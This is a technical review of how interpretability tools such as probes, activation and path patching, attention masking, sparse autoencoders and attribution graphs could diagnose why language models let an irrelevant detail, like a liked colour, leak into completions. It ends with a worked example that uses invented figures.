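The first term is the koala content, which is the same no matter who likes koalas, apart from the weight $a$. A head whose query doesn't depend on tags will move this content into Michael's answer too, unless a later layer cancels it.

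Later studies found that tags are only part of the process. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) showed that models also encode the order in which people and attributes appear, and that editing this information changes the binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identified three ways of retrieving the answer to a question such as "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie":

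- By position: the model finds that "pie" is in the second clause and retrieves the person in that clause.
- By the word itself: it retrieves whatever is bound to "pie". This works only if the answer comes after the word in the question, as in "What does Ann love?", since information cannot flow backwards to an earlier token.
- By a direct pointer to the answer, which the model sets up earlier and then follows to "Ann".

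They separated the three methods by copying the vector at the last position of one prompt into another prompt, chosen so that each method would lead to a different answer. All nine models they tested, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of the methods. In a list of 20 clauses, retrieval by position worked well at the start and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring clauses. A formula combining all three methods predicted this model's output distribution with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for assuming every clause was equally likely.

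In a long list, this blurring could cause the model to assign one person's yellow to the next person. It poorly explains the prompt about Henry and Michael, which has only two people, one at the start and one at the end. Also, unlike the binding tasks, which always contain the right answer, this prompt has no information about what Michael likes, so no attribute carries his tag. A head that searches for one might attend to the first token, or it might read from "koalas" as the closest match. Nobody seems to have tested which happens.

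Some errors also occur because a model has the right binding but doesn't use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models a list of eight nouns paired with action words, then 64 random tokens, and asked for the word paired with one of the nouns. When a model answered wrongly, a simple linear classifier applied to its internal vectors identified the right word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. In a similar task, shifting the internal vector towards the classifier's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average.

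Binding errors can explain only some of the leakage, because the binding is correct in most prompts. In "He likes yellow. He works as a", the same man likes yellow and has the job, so a model with perfect binding would still connect the colour to him. In one of the leaks that Gonen and colleagues list, GPT-4o continued "She is a music lover. Her nephew was accused of" with "stealing her prized vinyl collection". It correctly identified the records as hers, but her taste in music still determined what her nephew stole.

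### Intrusion heads

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues looked for the attention heads through which irrelevant text impairs a model's answers. They tested five base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. The main prompts were factual statements to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is". The researchers put either an irrelevant sentence of about 12 tokens or an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens before each prompt.

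The short prefixes lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen. The long prefixes lowered it by 0.5 to 1.9 in all five.

This was not because every head attended to the prefix. When the prefix stated the answer in a sentence like "Germany's capital city is Berlin", some heads in the middle layers gave 19–27% of their attention to the answer. They gave only about 1% to unrelated filler.

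To find the heads that did respond to irrelevant text, the researchers gave each head an intrusion score:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)} \,\max\!\Big(0,\; g_h^{(i,\text{ no prefix})} - g_h^{(i,\text{ prefix})}\Big)$$

Here $a_h^{(i)}$ is the head's total attention from the last position to the irrelevant prefix in prompt $i$, and $g_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the right answer. A head scores highly if it attends strongly to the prefix and contributes less to the right answer's logit when the prefix is present. The highest-scoring heads are the intrusion heads. Most are in the last third of the layers, including 17 of the top 20 in Llama.

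Much of these heads' attention to the prefix would otherwise have gone to the start marker. In Llama, a short prefix drew 9% of their attention, and the start marker lost 8%. In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, the prefix drew 23–25%, and words in the question that state the relation, such as "capital", also lost attention (9%).

At least nine of each model's top ten heads for factual questions stayed in the top ten when the researchers recomputed the scores for arithmetic problems and for questions about several documents. The instruction-tuned version of Llama shared 13 of its top 20 late-layer intrusion heads with the base model. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem to create a new set of such heads, though it could change how strongly they affect an open completion.

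### What these heads write

In the split described earlier, each intrusion head's write $o$ has two parts:

$$o = P + U$$

$P$ is the sum of everything the head moves from the prefix, and $U$ is the sum of everything it moves from other positions. The researchers measured how each sum affected the right answer and the distractor, a word such as "Computers" from the irrelevant text. The table shows the changes caused by a short prefix, summed over 20 heads. The scale differs between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

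| Model | Right answer: total change | Right answer: from $P$ | Distractor: total change | Distractor: from $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

$P$ promotes the distractor but does little to suppress the right answer, which loses support because $U$ weakens. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the largest drop is in what the heads take from the last position. The intrusion score selects heads whose support for the right answer falls, so that fall is expected. The distractor's rise is a more independent finding, because the score does not use it.

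The share of the distractor's rise that comes from $P$ ranges from 32% in Mistral to 94% in Qwen. In Mistral, more than half of the rise comes from the words in the question that state the relation. Those words presumably absorbed some of the prefix's content in earlier layers, and the heads then read it from them. Cho and colleagues found that the internal vectors of general words vary more from sentence to sentence than those of specific words, which suggests that general words absorb more from their surroundings. In a leakage prompt, "works", "as" and "a" could absorb content from "yellow".

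When the researchers compared the irrelevant prefix with neutral filler of the same length instead of with no prefix, the distractor's gain remained, but much of the right answer's loss disappeared. Putting any text before the question may therefore cause much of the weakening of $U$.

### The effect of masking the prefix

One remedy is to stop the intrusion heads from reading the prefix. Masking sets the prefix scores to minus infinity before softmax, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero. If the prefix had a total weight of $a$, the remaining weights summed to $1-a$ and must now sum to one. Softmax therefore divides each of them by $1-a$. The head's new write is

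$$o_{\text{mask}} = \frac{U}{1-a}$$

and subtracting the old write, $P + U$, gives

$$o_{\text{mask}} - o = -P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

Masking removes the prefix's part and amplifies everything else. With $a = 0.3$, the second term adds 43% to $U$. In an invented example, a head gives "yellow" a weight of 0.3, which adds 1.2 to the logit of "school", and the rest of the head's output adds 0.7 to the logit of "teacher". Masking "yellow" removes the 1.2 and raises the 0.7 to 1.0. "Teacher" therefore gains 1.5 relative to "school", of which 0.3 comes from the amplification.

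One drawback of this amplification is that masking "yellow" also strengthens any of its content that has already leaked into the words after it, because that content is part of $U$. The formula also holds the head's inputs fixed, but masking a head in an early layer changes the inputs to later heads.

### How much accuracy masking recovers

The researchers then tested masking on four tasks with added irrelevant material. Two consist of arithmetic word problems (GSM-DC and GSM-IC). The others are general questions with extra Wikipedia paragraphs (HotpotQA) and medical questions with extra abstracts (PubMedQA). They measured the percentage of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered:

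| Task | Mask about 10 intrusion heads | Mask the top 20 | Replace the vector at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |
| Mean | 56.9 | 30.5 | 97.6 |

The ten heads are about 1% of a model's heads. The researchers chose them once, using factual questions, and left out heads that also retrieve answers from helpful text. Masking more heads helped less, probably because the top 20 include some that retrieve answers. With eight extra paragraphs in HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and masking the ten heads raised it to 47%.

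Results varied widely around the 57% mean. The same mask did not help Llama with four extra paragraphs instead of eight. In Pythia, adding one medical abstract happened to raise accuracy, and masking lowered it by 9 percentage points. On PubMedQA, masking ten heads recovered 63% overall, but 45% in the settings where the researchers tried all three interventions. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall mean to about 52%.

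Masking heads had a much smaller effect on single-token answers. In Llama, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, and masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009. This may be because the longer tasks contain distractors that resemble the real evidence, and the model has to avoid them over many generated tokens. Leakage prompts are more like the single-token questions, so masking would probably recover less than 57% for them.

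At each step of the answer, when only two layers remained, the researchers replaced the vector at the last position with the one from a run without the irrelevant text. This undid nearly all of the damage, but that is not very surprising, because the vector at that point already contains most of what the model needs for its next token. The result shows that little of the damage arises in the last two layers, but not which earlier layers caused it.

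### Blocking reads and restoring writes

In a further experiment, Kukreja and colleagues blocked all the heads in the middle third of the layers from attending to the prefix from the last position. This raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. They then let the heads attend to the prefix but replaced their outputs at the last position with those from a run without the prefix. This recovered 41–90% of the lost logit in four of the models. The exception was Qwen, where short prefixes had raised the logit to begin with and the replacement recovered nothing with long ones.

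Little of the damage in these layers therefore travels directly from the prefix to the last position. More of it must come through changes elsewhere, such as in the vectors of the question's own words or in the last position's query. Restoring the writes corrects the effects of all these routes, while blocking the reads corrects only the direct one. However, restoring the writes is not a practical remedy because it requires a run without the irrelevant text. It also removed 33–87% of the benefit when the prefix contained the right answer.

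The intrusion heads, most of which are in later layers, seem to read the prefix directly. An attention head uses keys to determine how well each position fits its query, and values to determine what content it moves. Replacing the keys and values at the prefix positions with those of neutral filler recovered part of the benefit of masking in the models where masking helped. Removing copying heads' contribution to the intrusion heads' queries changed the right answer's log-probability by at most 0.005.

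Attention could therefore still be the cause of leakage even if the attention weight from the last position to "yellow" is small. To be sure of removing attention's contribution, one would have to block every later position from attending to "yellow" at all layers.

### From factual questions to open completions

The results for $P$ should carry over best, because a distractor's score can rise whether or not the question has a right answer. The closest measurement to leakage concerns words in the same category as the distractor. Compared with neutral filler, an irrelevant prefix made the intrusion heads promote these words 16–56% as strongly as the distractor, depending on the model. The related words need not be in the prompt. However, the study measured only what the heads write directly and didn't test whether that was enough to change an answer.

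The weakening of $U$ is harder to transfer. After "The capital of Germany is", the question's own words strongly support "Berlin", and the distractor rarely becomes the answer. "He works as a" supports many jobs, none strongly. If "yellow" weakens that support, common jobs such as "teacher" could lose some of their lead, and "school" would need a smaller boost to overtake them. But $U$ could just as well weaken equally for all jobs, leaving their order unchanged.

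The intrusion score can only be computed for a prompt that has a right answer. For an open completion, one could substitute the model's top answer to the control prompt, but "teacher" is only the most likely job, so a fall in its logit is not necessarily an error. A better score for leakage would multiply the attention on "yellow" by how much the head raises the logit of "school" relative to other jobs. The heads it selects may differ from the intrusion heads.

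"He likes yellow" is also less clearly irrelevant than "Computers are useful", because it describes the person the next sentence is about. A head that attends to it may be doing what training rewarded. If the prompt said "He likes surgery", the same head should use that information. Kukreja and colleagues had to specify which positions held irrelevant text to mask them, and masking the colour in a leakage prompt would likewise require deciding that it is irrelevant.

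## Internal tests that tell the causes apart

Each of the five causes should leave a different trace inside the model. For the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", the table lists the trace expected from each cause, the edit that should remove the increase in the probability of "school", and the result that would count against that cause.

| Cause | Internal sign | Edit that should remove the lift | Result that counts against it |
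|---|---|---|---|
| Vector overlap | Tokens gain in proportion to their output vector's overlap with that of "yellow" | Remove the overlap from the output vector of "school" | "School" keeps its lift |
| Next-token priors | "School" is already close behind the top job in the control prompt | None, because priors affect which word wins and not the lift itself | "School" wins from far down the control prompt's ranking |
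| Stored associations | Content that favours "school" first appears in an MLP layer's output, at "yellow" or at the last position | Replace those MLP outputs with the ones for a neutral word | The lift survives replacement in both places |
| Copying heads | The same heads raise "yellow" even more than "school" | Remove the part of their writes that points along the output vector of "yellow" | "Yellow" loses its lift but "school" does not |
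| Attention spread | Many heads give "yellow" a little weight, as they would any word in its place | Set the small attention weights to zero and keep the large ones | A few heads read "yellow" strongly and carry the lift |

More than one row can be true. For example, if copying raises "school" through overlapping vectors, the edits for copying and for overlap would both remove the increase.

Blocking all attention to "yellow" is missing from the table because it would remove the lift whatever the cause.

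### Reading what a vector contains

The weakest tools read a model's internal vectors without changing them. They can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

A probe is a small classifier trained on internal vectors. Given a vector $x$, it estimates the probability that a concept is present:

$$P(\text{concept}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(p\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training the probe sets the direction $p$ and the constant $b$. One could train a probe to recognise yellow things and apply it at the last position of the job prompt. A high score would mean that information about the colour had reached the position from which the model answers, but later layers might not use it.

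Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives an example of readable information with no visible effect. In a Qwen model solving problems such as $(a+b)\times c$, a direction in the residual stream clearly distinguished addition from subtraction in the inner step. Quirke added this direction during generation to try to switch the model from one operation to the other. The model gave the other operation's answer in none of the 32 trials for each switch, which makes a true rate above about 11% unlikely. The result is weaker for one of the two switches, because the edit hardly affected the model in that case.

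Projecting intermediate states onto the vocabulary, a technique often known as the logit lens, needs no training. It treats the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as if it were the final one and compares it with the output vectors:

$$z_w^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell)}\cdot u_w$$

If "bus" rises in the token ranking at the position of "yellow" after a certain MLP layer, that layer may store the association. A low ranking is harder to interpret, because middle layers can represent content along directions that don't match the output vectors. Geva and colleagues found such a case in factual recall, where attention heads extracted answers that ranked low at the subject's position.

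Direct logit attribution is the most informative of the three, because it divides the actual logit among the heads and the words they read. But it doesn't count the contribution of a head that passes "yellow" to an MLP layer, which then raises the logit for "school". Such indirect effects matter in practice. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that they could predict the effect of removing a feature much better when they included its indirect effects.

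### Forbidden concepts and average attention

A study of words that a model is told not to use shows the limits of reading tools. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", followed by "Include white bear in the description", "Do not mention white bear" or nothing. They tested 17 concepts in 136 contexts.

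Probes easily detected the forbidden concepts. At the positions of the concept's name, the average probe score after layer 4 was 0.88 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.87 when it requested the concept and 0.07 when it left the concept out. However, the scores were already 0.80, 0.80 and 0.22 at layer 0, before any attention head or MLP layer had acted, so much of what the probe detected was just the word. A probe at the position of "yellow" would find yellow in any model, whether or not that model leaked.

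Average attention to the concept's name barely differed, at about 1.2% when the prompt requested the concept and 1.0% when the prompt forbade it. (The paper's text gives 0.1% for the second figure, but the difference it reports implies 1.0%.) Forbidding an unrelated concept instead made no significant difference either, though this comparison had only seven pairs.

A few heads differed much more. Head 4 in layer 14 gave the name 6.8 percentage points more attention when the prompt forbade the concept than when it requested it, and nine other heads gave it 1.9 to 5.9 points more. The model has 1,024 heads, so a 6.8-point change in one head moves the overall average by less than 0.01 points. The average attention weight on "yellow" could likewise be small even if one head attends to it strongly.

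These differences do not show what the heads do. In the example prompts, the forbidden name comes last, while three words follow the requested one, so a head that attends more to recent words could produce some of the difference. Head 4 in layer 14 also differed most in the comparison with an unrelated prohibition, by 5.3 points, which makes a specific response more plausible. But its p-value there was 0.0057, and about six of 1,024 heads would reach that level by chance. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational. To find out whether such heads affect the output, one has to change something and rerun the model.

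### Activation patching

To test leakage with activation patching, one would run the prompt with "yellow", run it again with a neutral word of the same number of tokens, and record every vector. The equal length matters because each position then has a counterpart. One would then rerun the "yellow" prompt with a single vector from the neutral run and calculate how much of the lift disappears:

$$\text{share removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{lift after the patch}}{\text{lift before the patch}}$$

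The patch can also go the other way, from the "yellow" run into the neutral one, to see whether it creates the lift. The two versions answer different questions, and they can disagree when several components are involved:

| How the model produces the lift | Neutral vector for one head in the "yellow" run | "Yellow" vector for one head in the neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| One head does all the work | Removes the lift | Creates the lift |
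| Either of two heads is enough | Changes little | Creates the lift |
| Two heads must act together | Removes the lift | Changes little |

An experimenter who only removes vectors would miss both heads in the second case, and one who only inserts them would miss both in the third.

Replacing the whole residual stream also shows where the information is at each layer. At the position of "yellow", replacing it before the first layer changes the word, so it removes the entire lift. Replacing it after the last layer has no effect, because no later layer uses that position. In the layers between, the effect shrinks at "yellow" and grows at later positions as attention heads move the information. Velmurugan used this approach to find the depth at which a number's influence on the choice of an animal reached the last position.

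Patching locates an effect but does not necessarily explain it. If replacing the vector at "yellow" after layer 10 removes the lift, the vector could have carried a copy of the word, an association added by an MLP layer, or both. One has to patch smaller parts of the model to distinguish these possibilities.

### Patching a single path

Path patching changes what one component receives from another while leaving everything else as it was. Suppose that head $A$ writes to the residual stream and head $B$ reads from it in a later layer. In the "yellow" run, one changes only the input to $B$:

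$$x_B' = x_B - o_A^{\text{yellow}} + o_A^{\text{neutral}}$$

Here $o_A$ is the output of $A$ in each run. One then recomputes $B$ and measures the change in the logit of "school". If the lift falls, the route from $A$ through $B$ contributes to it. Patching $A$ as a whole would have combined the effect of this route with the effects of all the others.

Path patching helps separate the causes because the replacement can be limited to an attention head's query, its keys or the content it moves. If "yellow" changes the answer through the keys, it affects where the head reads. The same attention pattern would leak with one word and not with another if the effect comes through the content. Replacing the keys, the content, both or neither gives a two-by-two experiment.

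The drawback is that there are too many paths to test. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has more than 500,000 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting MLP layers or longer chains. Researchers have to choose a few paths with a reading tool or ordinary patching, and may miss the important ones.

### Blocking attention between two positions

The masking that Kukreja and colleagues used on irrelevant prefixes can also stop chosen positions from reading a single word. Three versions of this edit are useful for "yellow":

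- Block only the last position from reading "yellow". Any lift that remains must have come through the words in between.
- Block only the words in between. Any lift that remains comes from direct reading by the last position.
- Block both. The lift relative to the neutral word must now be exactly zero, because the remaining positions no longer depend on the word. Any other result means that the code has a bug.

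Repeating the first two tests on a few layers at a time shows in which layers the reading takes place. As with any masking, part of the change in the logits comes from the extra attention weight on the other words, but applying the same mask to the neutral prompt corrects for much of this.

Blocking tests which route a word's influence takes through the model, not what causes the association. If the last position reads "yellow" directly in layers 15 to 20, that result fits copying, stored associations and overlap equally well, and it doesn't explain why the heads read the word.

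### Removing learned features

A head write or a residual-stream vector usually contains many kinds of content at once. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. These are networks trained to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If a feature has strength $f$ and direction $v$, removing it gives

$$x' = x - f\,v$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used such features to trace how a model produces a behaviour, because whole heads and neurons mix too many functions to interpret easily. In the job prompt, one might remove a "school bus" feature at the position of "yellow" while keeping the colour. If that removed the lift, it would be strong evidence that the association was present before any head moved the content.

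This evidence depends on the quality of the dictionary, which can miss a concept or divide it among many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but found none. Removing one school bus feature could similarly leave several others in place, so the lift could survive even if the association is stored.

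### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph combines these ideas into a map of how features led to one output. To build such graphs, Ameisen and colleagues trained substitutes for the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each substitute reproduces the layers' outputs from a dictionary of up to 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at a given token. When the largest substitute replaced the small model's MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's for half of the test prompts.

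To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, as error terms, and freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation. The rebuilt model then gives exactly the original output, and the effect of one feature on a later one becomes a simple product:

$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } t = f_s \times w_{s\to t}$$

The strength of feature $s$ is $f_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$ through the frozen heads and the residual stream. Since a full graph can have millions of connections, a program removes the least influential parts. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

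For "yellow", such a graph could help distinguish stored associations from overlap and copying. A stored association should appear as a chain from a colour feature to a school bus feature to the logit of "school", while overlap or copying should appear as a more direct connection from the colour to the logit. But the substitute might compute its results differently from the original, so the graph is a hypothesis to test by changing features in the original model. When the researchers did this, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. The graphs were less accurate for effects that passed through more layers.

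A graph of this kind cannot explain why a head attended to "yellow", because the frozen attention weight is a constant inside $w_{s\to t}$. If a head gives "yellow" a weight of 0.3, the graph includes 0.3 times the effect of the content but does not show what produced the 0.3. The graph would be the same whether the head attends to any personal detail or "yellow" got that weight only because the other words scored badly.

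Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", but it doesn't show that heads read from the first "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

The graphs also include only active features. If leakage happens because a feature that normally suppresses irrelevant details fails to activate, the graph for the leaking prompt could not show that feature. Comparing that graph with one for a prompt that doesn't leak might reveal the missing feature.

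### Explaining where a head reads

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention scores. If one writes the residual-stream vectors behind the query and the key as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$q\cdot k = \sum_i\sum_j f_i\,g_j\,\big(v_i^{\top} M\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

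An attention head's score can be split into terms $f_i g_j\, v_i^\top M v_j$, one for each pair of features. Here $f_i$ is the strength of a feature at the position the head attends from, $g_j$ is the strength of a feature at the position it attends to, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions, and $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose a head's score for "yellow" is 3.0 (invented figures). If the pair "about to name a job" and "something about this person" contributes 2.2, while "about to name a job" and "colour" contributes only 0.3, the head attends to personal details in general, including relevant ones, so suppressing it could do harm.

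In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied the name relied on features at "Sally" for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed these features from the heads' keys, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads responded when the colour matched the fruit, and others when it did not. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

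The score for "yellow" is only part of the explanation, because "yellow" could also outscore "works" if something lowered the score of "works". The method gives the terms for every position, including negative terms, but researchers still have to search by hand for the terms that mattered.

A successor, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026), makes it easier to examine a head across ordinary text. Researchers can browse the places where a head attends most strongly, split its scores and outputs into features, and trace which earlier head supplied a feature. The team already knew that one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was part of a mechanism for measuring line width, and found that it also had an unrelated use, connecting the pieces of long words and of years such as 1776.

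Leakage tests can mislead when a head attends to one word but reads content that an earlier head wrote there about something else. In a text about Zambia, another head, at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", gave the word "a" an attention weight of 0.87. The word "a" had nothing to do with either country, but an earlier head had written content about Zambia at its position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Similarly, in a job prompt, a head that seems to read "works" or "a" could be reading content from "yellow".

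Several other methods address the same gap:

- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions that determine attention scores. It was able to locate those for word categories and for binding in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which would help with prompts like the one about Henry's koalas.
- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* identifies the signals that cause a head to read from one token to another, using a single run and no substitute model.
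- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the attention layers themselves with many simpler units. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, anyone can now generate graphs with such units for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B.

### How interventions can mislead

Causal tools can also produce wrong results, partly because they put the model in states that never occur naturally. Setting a head's output to zero is one example, since later layers may depend on the head's average output. Replacing the output with the head's output on a neutral prompt is usually safer.

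Patching only part of a vector carries a subtler risk. Quirke cites work showing that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose that the vectors in the "yellow" and neutral runs differ by 4 units along a direction $d$, which later layers ignore. Another direction $r$, at right angles to $d$, strongly affects "school" but is the same in both runs. An experimenter who has mistaken the diagonal between them for the "yellow direction" patches along $v=(d+r)/\sqrt{2}$. The vector then changes by

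$$\big(4d\cdot v\big)\,v = 2d + 2r$$

The $2r$ changes the logit of "school", even though $r$ played no part in the original difference. Replacing the whole vector would have changed only $d$ and had no effect. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole vector, this kind of artefact is a likely explanation. The same check is worthwhile for any edit that removes a single direction or feature.

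Other heads can also compensate for a removed one. Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3–10% of the heads to alter the model's answers. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suggest that when one head stops reading a word, another in a later layer starts to read it.

Suppose one head contributes 0.8 of a lift of 1.2, and a later head makes up 0.5 of that when the first is removed. Removing the first head lowers the lift by only 0.3. With the other heads frozen, the lift would fall by the full 0.8. An experiment should report both results, because the frozen result better describes what the head did in the original run, while the unfrozen result better predicts whether disabling the head would fix the leakage. For a small group of heads, one can also test every combination, as Quirke did with all 31 in each group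 of five.

Testing heads on the prompts used to select them exaggerates their importance. Suppose that none of 1,024 heads has a real effect on the lift, but that each head's measured effect, averaged over the prompts, has a random error of about 0.05. The largest average would still be around 0.16, and the top 20 would add up to about 2.4, twice the lift in the earlier examples. On new prompts, the expected total for those same 20 heads would be zero. A test therefore needs new prompts about yellow, as well as prompts with other concept words and sentence patterns.

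A head that passes when tested on new prompts of the same type may still have a broader role. Quirke found a head in Qwen that seemed important for arithmetic. In a larger test, disabling the selected component spoiled about 9% of arithmetic answers, but also up to 10% of answers on other tasks, mostly calculations with times. A head found with colour prompts could similarly carry personal details of every kind.

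### A stress test of head roles

An edit can also appear to work because almost any edit of that size or type would have the same effect. Placebo edits check for this by keeping everything about the intervention the same except the content under test.

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head because removing it damages a task, a probe can identify the task from its output, and restoring that output repairs the damage. Quirke used placebos to test this reasoning and asked whether the same output could also transfer the computation to a different prompt, for instance by making a model add where the prompt asked it to subtract. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, identifying properties of digits, and calculating with dates and times.

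In the usual tests, 13 of 18 combinations of a model and a task (including factual questions as a control) had a group of five heads whose removal mainly damaged that task, and probes on the selected heads identified the type of task with 76–93% accuracy. But when Quirke moved head outputs between prompts, none of the heads clearly transferred the computation in about 8 of the 15 combinations that involved one.

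The results for time problems in Qwen show why the placebo was necessary:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the five selected heads | The right answer's log-probability falls by 1.875 on time problems and by at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Restore the leading head's output at the prompt's positions | Repairs 82% of the damage from removing it |
| Move that output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rises by 1.209 |
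| Placebo: move it between prompts that need the same computation | The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rises by 1.338 |

Compared with the placebo, the rise of 1.209 no longer looks like a successful transfer of addition. The head seems to have carried broad information about the source prompt, which also made unsuitable answers more likely.

Despite these failures, the heads may contain transferable computation that the method is not sensitive enough to detect. Quirke tested the method's sensitivity on cases where a transfer should succeed. When a Qwen prompt left the task open, adding a known task vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, an edit of this type did override the instruction, raising the rate from 4% to 94%. The best random edit reached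 33%. The edit worked in only one of three training runs because the other two had not formed a compact state to transfer.

Leakage prompts should be an easier case. "He works as a" leaves the job open, so content from "yellow" has no explicit instruction to override. The claim is also more modest, since a head only has to carry an association and not a whole computation. A transfer test could insert the write of a suspected head into the run with the neutral word, along with several placebos:

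| Source of the inserted head write | Result if the head carries an association between yellow and school buses |
|---|---|
| "He likes yellow" | "School" rises |
| "He painted the door yellow" | "School" still rises |
| "He likes purple" | "School" rises much less |
| A random vector of the same length | Little change |
| The neutral run itself | Exactly no change |

If "purple" raised "school" as much as "yellow" did, the head would be carrying more general information, such as the fact that a colour is present or that the man is described more specifically.

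### No published tests on leakage prompts

No study seems to have used these tools on leakage prompts in a language model. The most recent leakage study, by Chen and colleagues, measured written answers and next-token probabilities. Holtzman and West analysed stories, and Gonen and colleagues left explaining the leakage to future work. Kukreja and colleagues and Niu and colleagues did study model internals, but mainly with factual questions, and Velmurugan's patching experiment used numbers and animals.

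The most closely related study, *Follow the Flow* (2025), examined how the meaning of one word affects the internal vectors of others in open text-to-image models. For example, in "bats flying above a baseball stadium", "baseball" could turn the animals into sports equipment. In a closed model, where the researchers could examine only the images, this leakage of meaning rose to 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one. This fits their finding in open models that earlier words disproportionately influence the vectors of later ones. But those vectors guide image generation, not next-token prediction, so the result is only indirect evidence about "yellow" and "school".

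For text, base models would be the best place to start. Chen and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models from their probability measurements because these models gave the relevant pronouns almost no probability at the position they measured. To test a tuned model, one would first have to find the position where it begins to name the job and make sure the text before it is the same in both runs.

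## A worked diagnosis of one prompt

This example shows how a diagnosis could proceed for the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a". All numbers are invented for illustration, except those from named studies.

The control prompt is "He likes purple. He works as a". The two prompts differ only in the colour, and they have the same length if the model has a single token for each colour. But a control colour can leak too. Gonen and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave the man's job as "landscape architect" when he liked green. Purple suggests fewer jobs, but a real study should repeat the comparison with several colours.

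### Scoring the whole phrase

The outcome to measure is how strongly the model favours "school bus driver" over a fixed set of 20 other jobs:

$$S = \log P(\text{school bus driver}) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} P(\text{job}_j)\Big)$$

The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. In this section, the lift is the increase in $S$ when "yellow" replaces "purple".

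The 20 jobs should all fit after "a", as "teacher", "nurse" and "plumber" do. The set should exclude jobs that either colour might suggest, such as "taxi driver" or "florist". It should also exclude "bus driver", which is nearly the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) argues that different wordings of one answer compete for probability, so a rise in "bus driver" could hide part of the leak.

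| | After "purple" | After "yellow" | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "school" | 4% | 8% | 0.7 |
| "bus", given "school" | 20% | 74% | 1.3 |
| "driver", given "school bus" | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Whole phrase | 0.72% | 5.3% | 2.0 |

If the other jobs average 1% after both colours, $S$ rises from −0.3 to 1.7, a lift of 2.0. If the most likely of them is "teacher" at 5%, greedy decoding gives "teacher" after "purple" and "school bus driver" after "yellow".

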